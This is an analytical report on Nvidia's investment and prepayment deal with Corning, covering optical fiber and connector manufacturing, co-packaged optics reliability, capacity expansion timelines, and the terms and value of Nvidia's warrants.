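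Yield is the share of manufactured units that work. Yi and Wilkerson point out that a package's yield is the product of its parts' yields. Suppose a package has 32 optical engines and each has a 99% chance of surviving assembly. All 32 survive in only 72% of packages, compared with 97% if each engine's chance is 99.9%. Nvidia tests the engines before soldering them in, and promises "guaranteed 100% yield" in a summary on its website. Testing can keep faulty engines out of the package, but it cannot prevent damage during soldering or a badly attached fiber. TrendForce still listed engine yields among the possible limits this summer.

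Attaching the fiber is difficult because the light-carrying core of a single-mode fiber is only about 9 micrometers wide, and misaligning it by a micrometer or two loses light. A permanently attached fiber also gets in the way during assembly, and soldering heat can damage it. In Nvidia's Ethernet switch, light enters the photonic chip from above, and the fibers sit in a detachable connector that machines add at the end. This works well for assembly but adds an interface, and Yi and Wilkerson warn that manufacturers still have to prove such interfaces reliable at scale.

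Heat is another concern, because a change of a few degrees can detune the silicon rings. Lambda's co-packaged optics, tested in liquid-cooled switches, ran at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for ordinary transceivers, with the same throughput and 3.8% to 10.1% lower latency. But an optical engine beside a GPU would be next to a much hotter chip, whose power use varies with its workload.

Standards could matter as much as physics. Any maker's transceiver fits a standard socket, so buyers can make suppliers compete. Co-packaged parts have few such standards, and Yi and Wilkerson expect custom designs to slow adoption. Nvidia is large enough to set its own standards. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) notes that Nvidia uses the same optical hardware in its InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches to cut costs, and supports open standards where they suit it. This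 shared hardware is one of the better reasons to expect optical NVLink to follow once the scale-out switches are proven.

The main obstacle to light inside the rack is that copper is cheap and simple. Copper also needs less energy, about 5 picojoules per bit compared with 8 for Nvidia's co-packaged optical design, and has no laser to fail. Nvidia built a prototype that joined 576 Blackwell GPUs through plug-in transceivers, but Patel and colleagues judge that the transceivers made such a system too expensive to be practical. Co-packaged optics should cost less than that, but they still have to compete with copper wherever copper can reach.

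### How reliable are co-packaged links?

A brief interruption in one link can stop a training run across thousands of GPUs, so reliability may matter more than power. Nvidia previously claimed ten times the resilience of ordinary transceivers and now claims 15 times the network reliability. It attributes this to its switches having fewer separate parts and a quarter as many lasers.

The best independent evidence comes from Meta's tests of Broadcom's co-packaged switches, although Broadcom took part in the study. Kohli and Teissier report that the optical units ran for more than a million device-hours under stress without a link interruption, and that the average time between link failures was about five times as long as with transceivers.

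A million device-hours is equivalent to running one Broadcom switch, which has 64 of these 800-gigabit units, for 21 months. With no interruptions in that test, the true rate could still be as high as three per million device-hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across the 655,000 switch-side ends in Lambda's example, that would mean about two interruptions an hour. The true rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show that.

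The study found that permanent failures that technicians cannot repair on site occur at a rate below 66 per billion hours for each unit. At that rate, a switch with 64 units would fail at most once in 27 years on average, and an operator with 1,000 switches could expect up to 37 such failures a year. Each could disable a 64-port switch, but that seems manageable for a company with spare switches and considerably weakens the repair objection.

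Kohli and Teissier go further and write that fewer restarts would cut the cost of training by about half. This is hard to believe, because interruptions would have to waste at least half of what developers now spend on training. Lambda's cluster should eventually provide better evidence. Lambda's November announcement includes temperatures and latencies but no failure counts, and its claim that the optics have "up to 15x higher reliability" uses Nvidia's figure.

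### Surface-emitting lasers and micro-LEDs

Nvidia's silicon rings are one of several ways to put light next to a chip. Two alternatives, surface-emitting lasers (VCSELs) and micro-LEDs, need no separate laser module because they switch the light source itself on and off. VCSELs shine straight up from the chip, and manufacturers have shipped hundreds of millions of them in ordinary transceivers. Micro-LEDs are microscopic versions of the lights in a display. Both can use many slow channels instead of a few fast ones, which simplifies the electronics and leaves room for spare channels.

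The table compares the designs for a 3.2-terabit-per-second link. The energy figures cover the whole link and come from Kohli and Teissier's estimates in watts.

| Design | Channels | Reach | Picojoules per bit |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Silicon rings, 200 gigabits per channel | 16 | Kilometers | under 7.5 |
| VCSELs, 108 gigabits | 32 | 100 m | under 2 |
| VCSELs, 32 gigabits | 100 | 100 m | under 0.75 (expected) |
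| Micro-LEDs, Microsoft's demonstration | about 2,500 | 20 m | under 5 |
| Micro-LEDs, the startup Avicena | about 1,000 | No fiber in the test | 1 |

VCSELs look best in Kohli and Teissier's comparison, but both appear to work for Coherent, which makes VCSELs, and they rely on its reliability data. The lowest figure in the table is their expectation for a design that nobody has yet demonstrated as a complete link, while the figure for silicon rings describes hardware that customers can already buy. Avicena's result comes from a test with the light source directly facing the receiver. In Microsoft's test, with a fiber between the source and receiver, the optical parts alone needed 3.6 picojoules per bit.

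Spare channels may prove more valuable than the energy saving. A link with 512 slow VCSELs would fail about 100 times per billion hours in the worst case that Kohli and Teissier consider. They calculate that adding 10% more lasers to take over from broken ones would reduce this to about 10. Microsoft's design also replaces faulty channels while the link is running, and its engineers predict that it will be more reliable than copper. Silicon rings have a disadvantage because several often share one light path and a fault in one can affect its neighbors.

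The choice also matters to Corning because each type of link uses different fiber. Silicon rings use single-mode glass fiber, as long-distance links do. VCSEL arrays would need special strands with many glass cores, so that a rack could have thousands of optical channels without thousands of separate fibers. The micro-LED links use bundles of plastic fiber. The plastic loses half the light in about 5 meters, but the links can still reach 20 to 30 meters, which is enough for most scale-up connections. If micro-LEDs were widely used for those connections, glass-fiber plants would gain little from the switch away from copper.

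### What would a delay mean for the three plants?

A delay in optical scale-up would hardly affect current demand for Corning's products, which comes from scale-out links. Those links need fiber whether the switch uses transceivers or co-packaged optics. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to respond to the Kyber delay by selling many more of its current racks, which also need scale-out fiber.

A slower supply of GPUs would hurt more. 聯合新聞網 reports industry talk that a memory shortage will delay large volumes of Vera Rubin, the current generation, until the first half of 2027, and that suppliers of optical parts could suffer. But NVIDIA describes the product's start as "explosive". Even if the report is right, Corning has some protection. Weeks says Blackwell needs as many fibers per GPU as Rubin, so customers who buy the older systems while they wait would not need less fiber.

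A delay would postpone the largest possible increase in the number of fibers. Weeks's hypothetical all-optical system would use 144 scale-up fibers per GPU, so 100,000 GPUs would need 14.4 million extra strands, three times as many as in the scale-out example in the previous section. But scale-up links are short, and if they averaged 10 meters, the extra strands would total 144,000 km, 60% of the 240,000 km in that example. The number of fiber ends would rise from 9.6 million to 38.4 million.

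A delay would therefore hurt connector and assembly lines more than the furnaces that make fiber. How much more depends on what Corning installs in the three plants. Lines for ordinary data-center cables and connectors could serve the scale-out network from the first day, but lines that only attach fiber to chip packages would depend on how fast Nvidia's photonic switches sell. For large volumes, they would also depend on the scale-up network, which may not become optical before 2028.

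## How are fiber and connectors made, and what limits new capacity?

Fiber and connectors come from very different factories. A fiber plant is mostly automated and needs chemical equipment, furnaces and tall drawing towers. A connectivity plant also needs precise tools, but people do much of the assembly by hand. Corning recently opened an assembly plant in India about nine months after breaking ground, while adding capacity for preforms, the thick glass rods that manufacturers draw into fiber, usually takes 18 to 24 months. This helps explain how Corning could promise to increase its US connectivity capacity tenfold but its US fiber capacity by only 50%.

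### Making the preform

Ordinary glass contains too much iron and other metal to carry light far. Fiber manufacturers therefore make their glass from vapor, usually starting with silicon tetrachloride, a liquid that boils at about 58°C. Most metal impurities need much higher temperatures to evaporate, so they stay behind in the liquid.

Corning makes fiber by outside vapor deposition. A burner moves along a rotating rod, burning a vapor with a fuel gas such as hydrogen or methane, as RP Photonics' *Fiber Fabrication* explains. The flame produces fine white silica soot that sticks to the rod. The first layers become the core, which carries the light, and the later layers become the cladding around it, according to the Fiber Optic Association.

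The core needs a slightly higher refractive index than the cladding so that light meeting the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back inside. Manufacturers usually add germanium to the core to raise its index. The fiber maker OFS uses a related method with two torches, one that deposits germanium-doped soot in the center and one that deposits pure silica around it, according to Fibre Systems' *Manufacturing zero water peak single mode fiber*.

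Workers then remove the rod and heat the soot in a furnace. A drying gas, typically chlorine, removes hydroxyl, which is left by the flame and absorbs infrared light. The heat fuses the porous white soot into clear glass. Corning's *Innovations in Optical Fiber* reports the remaining contaminants in parts per billion.

Corning also used vapor-deposited glass to make its first low-loss fiber in 1970. That fiber lost about 17 decibels per kilometer, so only 2% of the light remained after one kilometer. Good modern fiber loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer at its best wavelength, which leaves 95% of the light after the same distance.

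The volume of glass stays the same when a preform, a glass rod, is drawn into fiber, so the rod's dimensions determine how much fiber it yields. Standard fiber is 0.125 mm wide without its coating. Finished preforms are typically 20 to 40 mm wide, according to the Chinese fiber maker Hengtong (2025). A 30 mm rod is 240 times as wide as the fiber, so each meter of rod yields 240 × 240 meters, or about 58 km. The largest industrial preforms are about 200 mm wide and 2 meters long, and each yields roughly 5,100 km.

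The hypothetical 100,000-GPU cluster from an earlier section, with 240,000 km of fiber, would need only 47 of these large preforms. A kilometer of bare fiber weighs 27 grams, so the preforms would contain about 6.5 tonnes of glass in total. The quantity of glass is therefore not much of a limit, but making it pure and uniform enough is difficult.

### Drawing, coating and testing

Fiber takes its final shape on a draw tower, which can be 30 meters tall, according to Heraeus' *Optical Fibers*. A mechanism at the top lowers the preform into a furnace at about 2,100°C. A drop of soft glass falls from the tip and pulls a thin thread behind it. The operator feeds this thread through the rest of the tower and attaches it to a motorized puller, according to Fiber Instrument Sales' *How Fiber Optics Are Made?*.

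Pulling the fiber faster makes it thinner, so the puller's speed controls the diameter. Hengtong says a sensor measures the fiber 1,000 times a second and the control system keeps its diameter within 0.1 micrometers of the target. When the fiber moves at 20 meters per second, that is one measurement every 2 cm.

Further down, the tower coats the glass with liquid plastic, which hardens under ultraviolet light. This protects the glass from scratches and moisture, since even a tiny surface flaw can grow into a break. The coating usually doubles the fiber's width to about 0.25 mm, so a thinner one can save a lot of space. Corning's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, describes a newer fiber that is 40% smaller and lets a cable of the same diameter hold twice as many strands.

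Typical published draw speeds seem to be 10 to 30 meters per second, and Heraeus gives a maximum of 2,500 meters per minute, or about 42 per second. At 20 meters per second, one tower could turn a 5,100-km preform into fiber in three days and produce about 630,000 km a year if it never stopped. It would use 32 grams of glass a minute. A faster tower would increase output only if the preform shop could deposit and sinter glass fast enough to supply it.

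Machines then pull every section of the fiber to a set tension, so weak spots break in the factory instead of in a customer's building. A common standard is the tension from hanging about 860 grams on the strand. Corning says it tests every centimeter this way.

### From fiber to finished links

Machines also do most of the cabling. They group colored fibers in loose tubes or flat ribbons, add strengthening material and form a plastic jacket around them. Corning's cable plant in Hickory, North Carolina, had 700 employees and 50 contract workers in October 2025, according to the North Carolina Department of Labor.

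Fitting connectors takes many more steps. A worker or machine cuts the cable, strips the coating from the fiber ends, cleans the glass and glues each fiber into a hole in a ferrule, a small ceramic or plastic block that holds it in position. The worker or machine then trims the ends, polishes them with finer and finer abrasives, inspects them under a microscope and measures how much light each connection loses.

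Data-center connectors often hold 12 or 16 fibers in one ferrule. Each fiber has to touch its counterpart when the connectors meet, so polishing must leave all the tips at almost the same height. If two single-mode cores are misaligned by one micrometer, the connection loses roughly 0.2 decibels, as much as a kilometer of good fiber. In a 50-meter link, the connectors can easily lose more light than the fiber.

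Corning also sells connectivity as pre-assembled systems that installers can plug together on site. Makhana Mornings' *Corning adds connectivity manufacturing as Chennai glass trials progress* (2026) points out that assembling them is a separate manufacturing task, so a supplier can add it without making more fiber.

The amount of labor is clearest in Reynosa, Mexico, where Corning has four plants and more than 17,000 workers, according to Corning's *Locations in Mexico*. The company calls one plant "assembly intensive" and says work at another ranges from manual assembly to robotic metalworking. Corning's optical business started there about 30 years ago with 1,000 employees. Corning employs just over 5,000 people in all of North Carolina, where it makes fiber and cable, according to Corning and Meta.

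This comparison is imperfect because the Reynosa plants also make cable and parts for home broadband, and because lower wages in Mexico weaken the case for automation. Still, 17,000 people is about a quarter of Corning's worldwide workforce, and optical communications brought in only 38% of its segment sales in 2025. Making connectivity products, at least as Corning does it in Mexico, takes a lot of workers.

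### How long does it take to add capacity?

Preforms are the slowest part to expand. In April, Hengtong (2026) gave 18 to 24 months as the standard time to add preform capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber* gives the same range, citing industry sources that DigiTimes interviewed. Borecraft's *Nvidia's fiber optics and copper partnership*, a trade analysis, calls 18 to 24 months a minimum. Hengtong also put preforms at 60% to 70% of the cost of making fiber.

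These sources may all be repeating one industry rule of thumb. In May, Hengtong itself gave a wider range, 12 to 24 months, but that was for fiber production as a whole, from board approval to output that has passed quality tests. Hengtong sells fiber, so it benefits when buyers expect a long shortage and order early.

The market research firm CRU gives better evidence that preforms are the bottleneck. In *Optical fibre prices rise as preform availability tightens*, Ali reports for CRU that many Chinese suppliers were close to their limits in early 2026, even though the country appeared to have enough preform capacity. Some of that capacity was idle and would take months to restart. A year or more for a new plant is therefore plausible, since a manufacturer has to put up the building, install gas systems and furnaces, and then adjust the process until the glass is consistently good.

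Corning makes all the glass for its fiber from raw materials and builds its own production equipment, so it does not depend on other companies for preforms but has to expand each stage of production itself. If new fiber capacity takes 18 to 24 months from the May announcement, it would be ready between November 2027 and May 2028. Corning could finish sooner if it started before the announcement or has room at an existing plant. Tom's Hardware expects capacity from the Meta and Nvidia projects in 2027 or later.

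Corning could also add drawing towers in the United States and supply them with preforms from its plants abroad. One large preform weighs about 140 kg, so shipping it is much easier than shipping 5,100 km of cable. The companies did not say whether the promised rise in "fiber production capacity" includes preforms.

Connectivity capacity can grow faster. Corning broke ground on a connectivity plant in Pune, India, in February 2026, according to Machinist's *Corning Incorporated breaks ground on optical connectivity manufacturing facility in Pune* (2026). Voice&Data reported that the plant was operating by early November. It makes products for data centers and telecom networks and sits next to a fiber plant that has run since 2012. Corning expected it to create several hundred jobs, according to Voice&Data's *New Corning plant in Pune to supply data centre connectivity*.

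Nine months is less than half the usual time for preforms, but it is counted from groundbreaking, while Hengtong's estimate is counted from board approval and so includes planning. Corning has not disclosed Pune's capacity, so the first phase may be small. *Corning starts optical connectivity output in western India* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that a larger plant will follow next door by 2027.

Connectivity capacity can be expanded faster, but it is still limited. In July, Corning's executives said that demand exceeded capacity for some of its most advanced connectivity products, according to Converge Digest. More preforms alone would not increase sales of those products, because Corning would still need more assembly lines.

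### Is helium holding back production?

Fiber makers use helium in the sintering furnace because it escapes from the softening glass more easily than other gases, leaving fewer bubbles. They also use it to cool freshly drawn fiber before coating. Corning wrote in its February 2026 annual report that supplies of helium and other materials appeared adequate.

By late March, conflict in the Middle East had cut helium supplies and started to affect some technology production, according to *Helium shortage has started impacting tech supply chains, execs say* (Baptista, 2026). Qatar normally produces nearly a third of the world's helium. The German broadcaster DW listed optical fiber among helium's uses in its report on the shortage.

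Neither outlet reported lower fiber output. Corning's optical sales grew 44% in the third quarter from a year earlier, according to AlphaSense's *Corning Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's October investor call. That growth makes a serious helium shortage at Corning seem unlikely, although stockpiles, recycling or higher prices could hide a milder one.

Corning also warned that some raw materials, which it did not name, face export restrictions. Germanium could be one, since China introduced export controls on it in 2023. But a fiber plant needs little germanium, because it is a small part of the core, and the core is only about 0.5% of the glass in a single-mode fiber.

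### Where does Corning make these products now?

Corning has optical plants in several countries. The table lists the locations in its annual report, plus the cable plant in Reynosa and the new connectivity plant in Pune.

| Product | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber | North Carolina | China, India, Poland |
| Cable | North Carolina | Poland, Mexico and smaller regional sites |
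| Connectivity | Texas | Mexico, Germany, Poland, China, India |

Texas is the only US state that Corning lists for "hardware and equipment", its regulatory term for connectivity products. The plant there is probably the optical site that Corning lists in Fort Worth. Corning does not publish output by site, so the Texas operation could be larger than its single entry suggests. But given the size of its Reynosa workforce, Corning probably makes most of its connectivity products for North America in Mexico.

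That arrangement has become less attractive for some products. Corning's newer connectivity systems contain more finished parts, so they are worth more when they leave the factory. According to AlphaSense, Corning executives said in October that this makes the systems harder to ship internationally, because shipping and tariff costs rise with their value. A US plant would be closer to the data centers and would avoid the tariff on the finished product, though not necessarily on imported parts. Corning would have to weigh these advantages against higher wages, or automate more than it does in Mexico.

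### What could "ten times" mean?

The two promises most likely mean that most of the new work will be assembly and that Corning is starting from a small US base. In a hypothetical case, Corning's US plants can make 100 units of fiber, and its US connectivity lines can use 10 of them.

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| US fiber capacity | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| US connectivity capacity, in units of fiber used | 10 | 100 | 90 |
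| Connectivity capacity as a share of fiber capacity | 10% | 67% | |

Connectivity gains more than fiber in this example, but that depends on connectivity's starting value. If it started at 2 units instead of 10, a tenfold rise would add only 18, compared with 50 for fiber. The two increases are equal when connectivity starts at about 5.6 units, or one-eighteenth of fiber's starting capacity. If connectivity started above 15, the expanded lines could use more fiber than all of Corning's US plants would make. A starting value that high seems unlikely because Corning also has to supply fiber for telecom networks and other cable makers.

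If Corning's US capacity to make finished links grows tenfold and its US fiber capacity grows by 50%, the ratio of link capacity to fiber capacity rises to about 6.7 times its current level, whatever the starting values. The increase is slightly smaller if fiber capacity grows by more than 50%. Corning could then turn a much larger share of its US fiber into finished links without sending it abroad.

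The promised jobs also suggest that Corning had a small US connectivity workforce to begin with. If that workforce grew tenfold, in line with capacity, and took all 3,000 new jobs, it would have started at only about 330 people. If automation doubled each worker's output, it would have started at 750. Output per worker would have to rise fivefold for the starting figure to reach 3,000. These estimates are rough, since some of the jobs will be in fiber or cable and the tenfold figure may include other sites, but they are all far below the 17,000 workers in Reynosa.

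The tenfold promise covers only the United States, so Corning's worldwide capacity will grow by much less. If US lines made up 5% of its connectivity capacity, for example, multiplying them by ten would increase the worldwide total by 45%, provided every foreign line kept running. The total would not grow at all if the new US lines only replaced the same amount of capacity in Mexico. The expansion in Pune and the unmet demand make it unlikely that Corning will only relocate production, but it could still move some products.

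Without a baseline or product mix, outsiders can't convert "ten times" into kilometers of fiber. If Corning could make a million cable assemblies a year, a tenfold rise would add nine million. If these had two fibers each and averaged 3 meters long, they would use 54,000 km of fiber a year. With 16 fibers each and an average length of 30 meters, they would use 4.3 million km, 80 times as much.

The size of a reported increase also depends on the unit. If Corning made five times as many connectors and each held 16 fibers instead of 8, it could correctly report a fivefold increase in connectors or a tenfold increase in connected fibers. That expansion would need far fewer new assembly lines than making ten times as many connectors.

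## What did Nvidia pay, and what did it get?

By the end of June 2026, Nvidia had paid Corning $500 million for rights to three million shares and, almost certainly, another $1.0 billion in advance for future deliveries. It also got a claim on some of Corning's output until the end of 2029 and, at no extra charge, an option to buy 15 million more shares at $180 each. Using the whole option would cost Nvidia $2.7 billion, which many headlines included in its investment. Corning's shares traded at about $111 on 4 December, so Nvidia currently has no reason to pay $180.

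### The terms of the two warrants

Corning disclosed the share deal in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 6 May. It had sold Nvidia a pre-funded warrant to buy up to 3 million shares and issued an ordinary warrant to buy up to 15 million more, according to MT Newswires' *Nvidia Gets Warrant to Purchase Up to 15 Million Shares of Corning* (2026). Corning (2026) disclosed more terms in its second-quarter report, without naming Nvidia.

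| | Pre-funded warrant | $180 warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Up to 3 million | Up to 15 million |
| Paid in May | $500 million | Nothing separately |
| Cost to exercise in full | $300 ($0.0001 a share) | $2.7 billion ($180 a share) |
| When Nvidia can exercise | Any time | Any time |
| Latest expiry | 6 May 2029 | 6 May 2029 |
| Reasons for earlier expiry | A "fundamental transaction" | The same, or the end of the partnership agreement |

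The pre-funded warrant works nearly like owning shares. Nvidia paid $166.67 a share in advance and can collect all three million shares for another $300. Corning already counts them as outstanding when it calculates its earnings per share. But a warrant holder normally cannot vote the shares until it exercises the warrant.

Exercising the $180 warrant makes sense only if the shares are worth more than that. If they never are, Nvidia can let the warrant lapse.

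A "fundamental transaction" in such contracts usually means a merger or a sale of the company. More important here, the $180 warrant also expires early, with some exceptions, if the companies terminate their partnership agreement. That gives Nvidia a reason to keep the agreement going, though a weak one while the shares trade so far below $180.

Resale is also limited. Corning took account of "lock-up provisions", which stop a holder from selling for a set time, when it valued the $180 warrant. The second-quarter report does not give their length or make clear whether they also cover the pre-funded warrant.

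### $300 million, $500 million or $3.2 billion?

The $500 million is all Nvidia paid for share rights in May. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Inks $500 Million Deal for Shares in Fiber Maker Corning* (2026) accurately described the payment as a purchase of rights to shares.

The $3.2 billion includes the $2.7 billion that Nvidia would pay if it exercised the $180 warrant in full. Broadband Breakfast reported the two parts separately, as a $500 million investment and a right to buy another $2.7 billion in stock. SiliconANGLE reached almost the same total, $3.24 billion, by valuing all 18 million shares at $180 each.

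CNBC combined the two parts into an investment of "up to $3.2 billion", and Corning repeated this on its website. Readers could easily mistake that figure for a budget. Weeks was clearer the next day, when he told CNBC that Huang had "an option to build about a $3 billion position in our equity", as Nellis reported.

Corning valued the warrants at $296 million on the day it issued them, which likely explains reports of $300 million. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia strikes optical AI infra supply deal with Corning* (2026) described them as "potentially worth another $2.7 billion", but that is the price Nvidia would pay for the shares if it exercised the warrants.

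Corning's valuation of the warrant seems low. With a share price of $166.67, a 4% interest rate and 40% annual volatility, the standard formula for a three-year option gives about $45 a share, or roughly $680 million in total. Corning may have assumed a lower volatility, and the lock-up and the risk of early termination also make the warrant worth less than an unrestricted option. Corning did not publish its assumptions, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

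### What have the warrants been worth since May?

Sources disagree about Corning's share price just before the announcement. The Next Web's *NVIDIA takes warrants for $500m in Corning stock* (2026) puts it in the mid-$150s, which would make the $180 at which Nvidia has the right to buy shares about 16% above the market price. MT Newswires' *Corning to Expand Optical Connectivity Capacity Under Nvidia Deal* (2026) lists a price of $204.42 on 6 May, up $7.92, which implies a previous close of $196.50 and would make $180 about 8% below the market price.

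The lower figure, $155 a share, fits Corning's accounts somewhat better than $196.50. Corning reported that the $500 million was close to the fair value of the pre-funded warrant. Three million shares would have cost about $465 million at the lower price and $590 million at the higher one. A lock-up could explain some of the difference between $590 million and $500 million, so the higher price is still possible.

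Corning's shares reached a record $271.78 on 30 June and had fallen to $130.25 by the morning of 27 October, according to ABC Money's *Corning Q3 2026 Beat Hides a Widening GAAP Gap* (2026). Corning reported strong quarterly results that day, but its shares rose only 1.36%, after losing more than 19% over the previous 20 trading days.

The table shows what Nvidia's rights would have been worth at each price. The last column is the profit from exercising the $180 warrant and selling the shares immediately, ignoring the lock-up.

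| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of 3 million pre-funded shares | Profit on 15 million shares at $180 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 June | $271.78 | $815 million | $1.38 billion |
| 27 October | $130.25 | $391 million | None |
| 4 December | about $111 | about $332 million | None |

At the June peak, Nvidia's $500 million investment was worth almost $2.2 billion on paper, although the lock-up may have prevented it from selling. By 4 December, the pre-funded shares were worth about a third less than Nvidia had paid. The $180 warrant still had some value because it runs until May 2029, but Corning's shares would have to rise by about 62% before exercising it would be worthwhile.

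Even in June, Nvidia had good reason to wait before exercising the $180 warrant. Exercising it would have tied up $2.7 billion, which could earn about $34 million a quarter at 5% interest. The 15 million shares would have earned only $4.2 million a quarter in dividends. An option holder in that position usually does better by keeping the cash and deciding shortly before the option expires.

For Nvidia, that would be in spring 2029. If new fiber capacity takes the usual 18 to 24 months, it should be ready by May 2028. Corning therefore cannot count on the $2.7 billion to build the three plants, because it might receive the money after they open, or never. If the warrant's terms allow cashless exercise, a common arrangement in which the holder accepts fewer shares instead of paying, Nvidia could take its profit without giving Corning any more cash.

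### How much did Nvidia pay in advance?

The advance payment probably matters more to the plants than the warrants do, but its size is uncertain. Huang called it "a multi-billion-dollar prepayment" on 7 May. According to Nellis, Weeks confirmed the payment and said it was separate from the equity investment, but did not give the sum.

Corning's accounts show a smaller amount. The customer deposit that it recorded in the second quarter, almost certainly from Nvidia, was $1.0 billion.

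Corning's accounts suggest that Nvidia had not paid much more than this by 30 June. Corning's liabilities for advance payments from all customers rose from $2.27 billion to $2.71 billion in the first half of the year. The new deposit, minus the value of the $180 warrant and deliveries under older agreements, accounts for all but about $70 million of that rise. Corning as a whole generated $2.08 billion of cash from operations in those six months, including the deposit.

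The simplest explanation is that Nvidia agreed to pay several billion dollars in installments, the first of which was $1.0 billion. Huang could also have been speaking imprecisely. Asianet Newsable's *GLW Stock Gains As Corning Tops Q3 Earnings Estimates* reports adjusted free cash flow of $661 million for the third quarter, which seems too low to include another multibillion-dollar installment, unless Corning's adjustments remove it.

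When Corning delivers an order, it deducts part of the deposit from the customer's bill. Such deposits are generally non-refundable, so a customer that orders too little risks losing money. Corning also asks other large customers for cash in advance.

Corning seems to have given Nvidia the $180 warrant partly as compensation for the deposit. Corning accounts for the warrant as a payment to a customer, much like a rebate, and will subtract its $296 million value from sales as it delivers the products. Even if Corning returned none of the $1.0 billion deposit before the end of 2029, interest on it until then at 5% a year would come to about $180 million. The warrant is worth more than that, so Corning may also be rewarding Nvidia for the size or length of its commitment.

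The two payments total $1.5 billion, three-quarters of the roughly $2.0 billion that Corning expects to spend on buildings and equipment across all its businesses in 2026. The optical segment spent only $328 million on these in the first half, so Corning received Nvidia's money well before it needed to spend it on optical plants. Corning did not assign either payment to a particular factory in the report.

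### What has Nvidia secured besides shares?

Nvidia and Corning have a commercial contract in addition to the warrants. Greenberg Traurig (2026), the law firm that represented Corning, calls it a "multiyear commercial and technology partnership agreement". The public documents from May contain few details of what it requires. According to The Next Web, the filing does not commit the companies to any volume or product line. The release from Nvidia and Corning contains no purchase volume, capacity reservation or promise of exclusivity.

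Nvidia has probably made some kind of purchase commitment, since a non-refundable deposit has a similar effect. To use up $1.0 billion by the end of 2029, it would have to buy about $275 million of products a year, or around 3% of Corning's optical sales at their third-quarter rate. Actual purchases could be much larger, because the deposit may cover only part of each bill.

Corning normally applies a customer's deposit to what that customer owes, so Nvidia probably plans to order at least some of the products itself rather than leave all the purchasing to data-center operators.

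The evidence that Nvidia reserved capacity is fairly strong, since such deposits secure rights to Corning's products. In May, RCR Wireless had already interpreted the deal as "a long-term priority purchase order" that would improve Nvidia's access to Corning's products. The companies have not disclosed how much Nvidia can claim or what priority it would have if Corning cannot supply everyone.

There is no comparable evidence of exclusivity, and Quartr describes Corning's customer agreements as non-exclusive. Nvidia could still have exclusive rights to a product the companies developed together, such as a connector for its photonic switches.

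### How does this compare with Coherent and Lumentum?

Nvidia invested more in two other optical suppliers in March 2026, putting $2 billion each into Coherent and Lumentum, which make lasers for its photonic switches. Those deals also included capacity rights and multibillion-dollar purchase commitments, according to The Next Web.

| | Coherent and Lumentum | Corning |
|---|---|---|
| Equity investment | $2 billion each | $500 million |
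| Option to invest more | Not part of the $4 billion | Up to $2.7 billion |
| Purchase commitment | Multibillion-dollar, with each company | No volume disclosed |
| Claim on output | Capacity rights | Rights to products until the end of 2029, amount undisclosed |

Nvidia has announced that Coherent has broken ground on an expansion of its plant in Sherman, Texas. The expansion is a useful comparison for Corning's plans because construction has started. The groundbreaking does not show how much of the building Nvidia's $2 billion pays for, since a company can spend money from new shares on anything it needs.

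In all three cases, Nvidia combined an equity investment with a claim on supply. A purchase contract alone would have secured the parts, as Meta's agreement with Corning does. The equity also gives Nvidia some protection against higher prices, because its shares in the suppliers should gain value if optical parts become scarce and suppliers charge more. That protection is limited at Corning, where fiber for data centers is only part of the business and the shares fell by more than half after June while optical sales kept growing.

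The Next Web also infers from the warrants that both companies expect significant revenue from the partnership within three years. That is plausible, but the expiry date is weak evidence for it. The supply agreement runs until 31 December 2029, almost eight months after the warrants expire, and Nvidia can profit from the warrants if Corning's shares rise for any reason.

### Is the money going in circles?

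Critics of Nvidia's investments often object that some of the money comes back to Nvidia as sales. If a chip company invests in a customer that spends the money on the company's chips, the company reports higher sales that it has partly paid for itself. Those sales may disappear when the investment stops.

Corning is a supplier, so its deal does not work that way. It can spend Nvidia's money on buildings, machines and wages, and it repays the deposit in optical products. None of this adds to Nvidia's chip sales. The deal does not artificially boost Corning's reported sales either, because Corning can count the deposit as revenue only as it delivers products, and it has to subtract the value of the $180 warrant.

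But that subtraction can be far smaller than the real cost to Corning's shareholders, because Corning fixed the warrant's value at $296 million and will not update it. If Nvidia had exercised the warrant at the June peak, it would have received shares worth $1.38 billion more than it paid, while Corning would still have subtracted only $296 million from sales. At December's price, the subtraction would be larger than the real cost.

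Sending the money to a supplier removes the suspicion that Nvidia is funding its own sales, but a broader version of the criticism still applies. Nvidia can afford to fund suppliers because data-center owners buy its chips, and Corning can fill its new plants only if the same owners keep building. If they cut their spending, Nvidia would lose chip sales, its shares in suppliers would probably lose value, and the suppliers would be left with capacity that Nvidia had encouraged them to build.

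The Bank of England described this kind of connection in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, which called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The report warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The warning was about AI financing in general. Of the three adjectives, "opaque" fits the Corning deal best, because Huang announced several billion dollars on television, Corning recorded $1.0 billion from an unnamed customer, and neither company has explained the difference in the documents discussed here.

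Weeks has argued that Corning's own exposure is modest. In October he told CNBC that most of its revenue comes from hyperscalers with strong balance sheets, and that he had "very little exposure at this moment to the neo clouds", according to Asianet Newsable. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out GPUs, often bought with borrowed money. Weeks also said that customers help pay for new capacity in advance and get the cash back as Corning delivers.

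This addresses the risk that a customer goes bankrupt without paying well, but it addresses the Bank's concern less well because hyperscalers are borrowing heavily too. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters. A hyperscaler with a strong balance sheet would probably survive a slump, but it could still postpone its next data center and the fiber for it.

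### Could Nvidia control scarce supply?

Nvidia's rivals, which include other sellers of processors for AI clusters and hyperscalers such as Google that design their own, also need optical links. If Nvidia has first claim on lasers from Coherent and Lumentum and on connectors from Corning, a rival with an equally good chip might have to wait for the parts to connect it.

The shares themselves give Nvidia little influence over Corning, since three million shares are about 0.35% of the company and all 18 million would be about 2%. US merger rules usually let a company acquire warrants without notifying the competition authorities, because warrants carry no votes. Exercising them can require a notice if the voting shares are worth more than a threshold, so the authorities could review the investment later.

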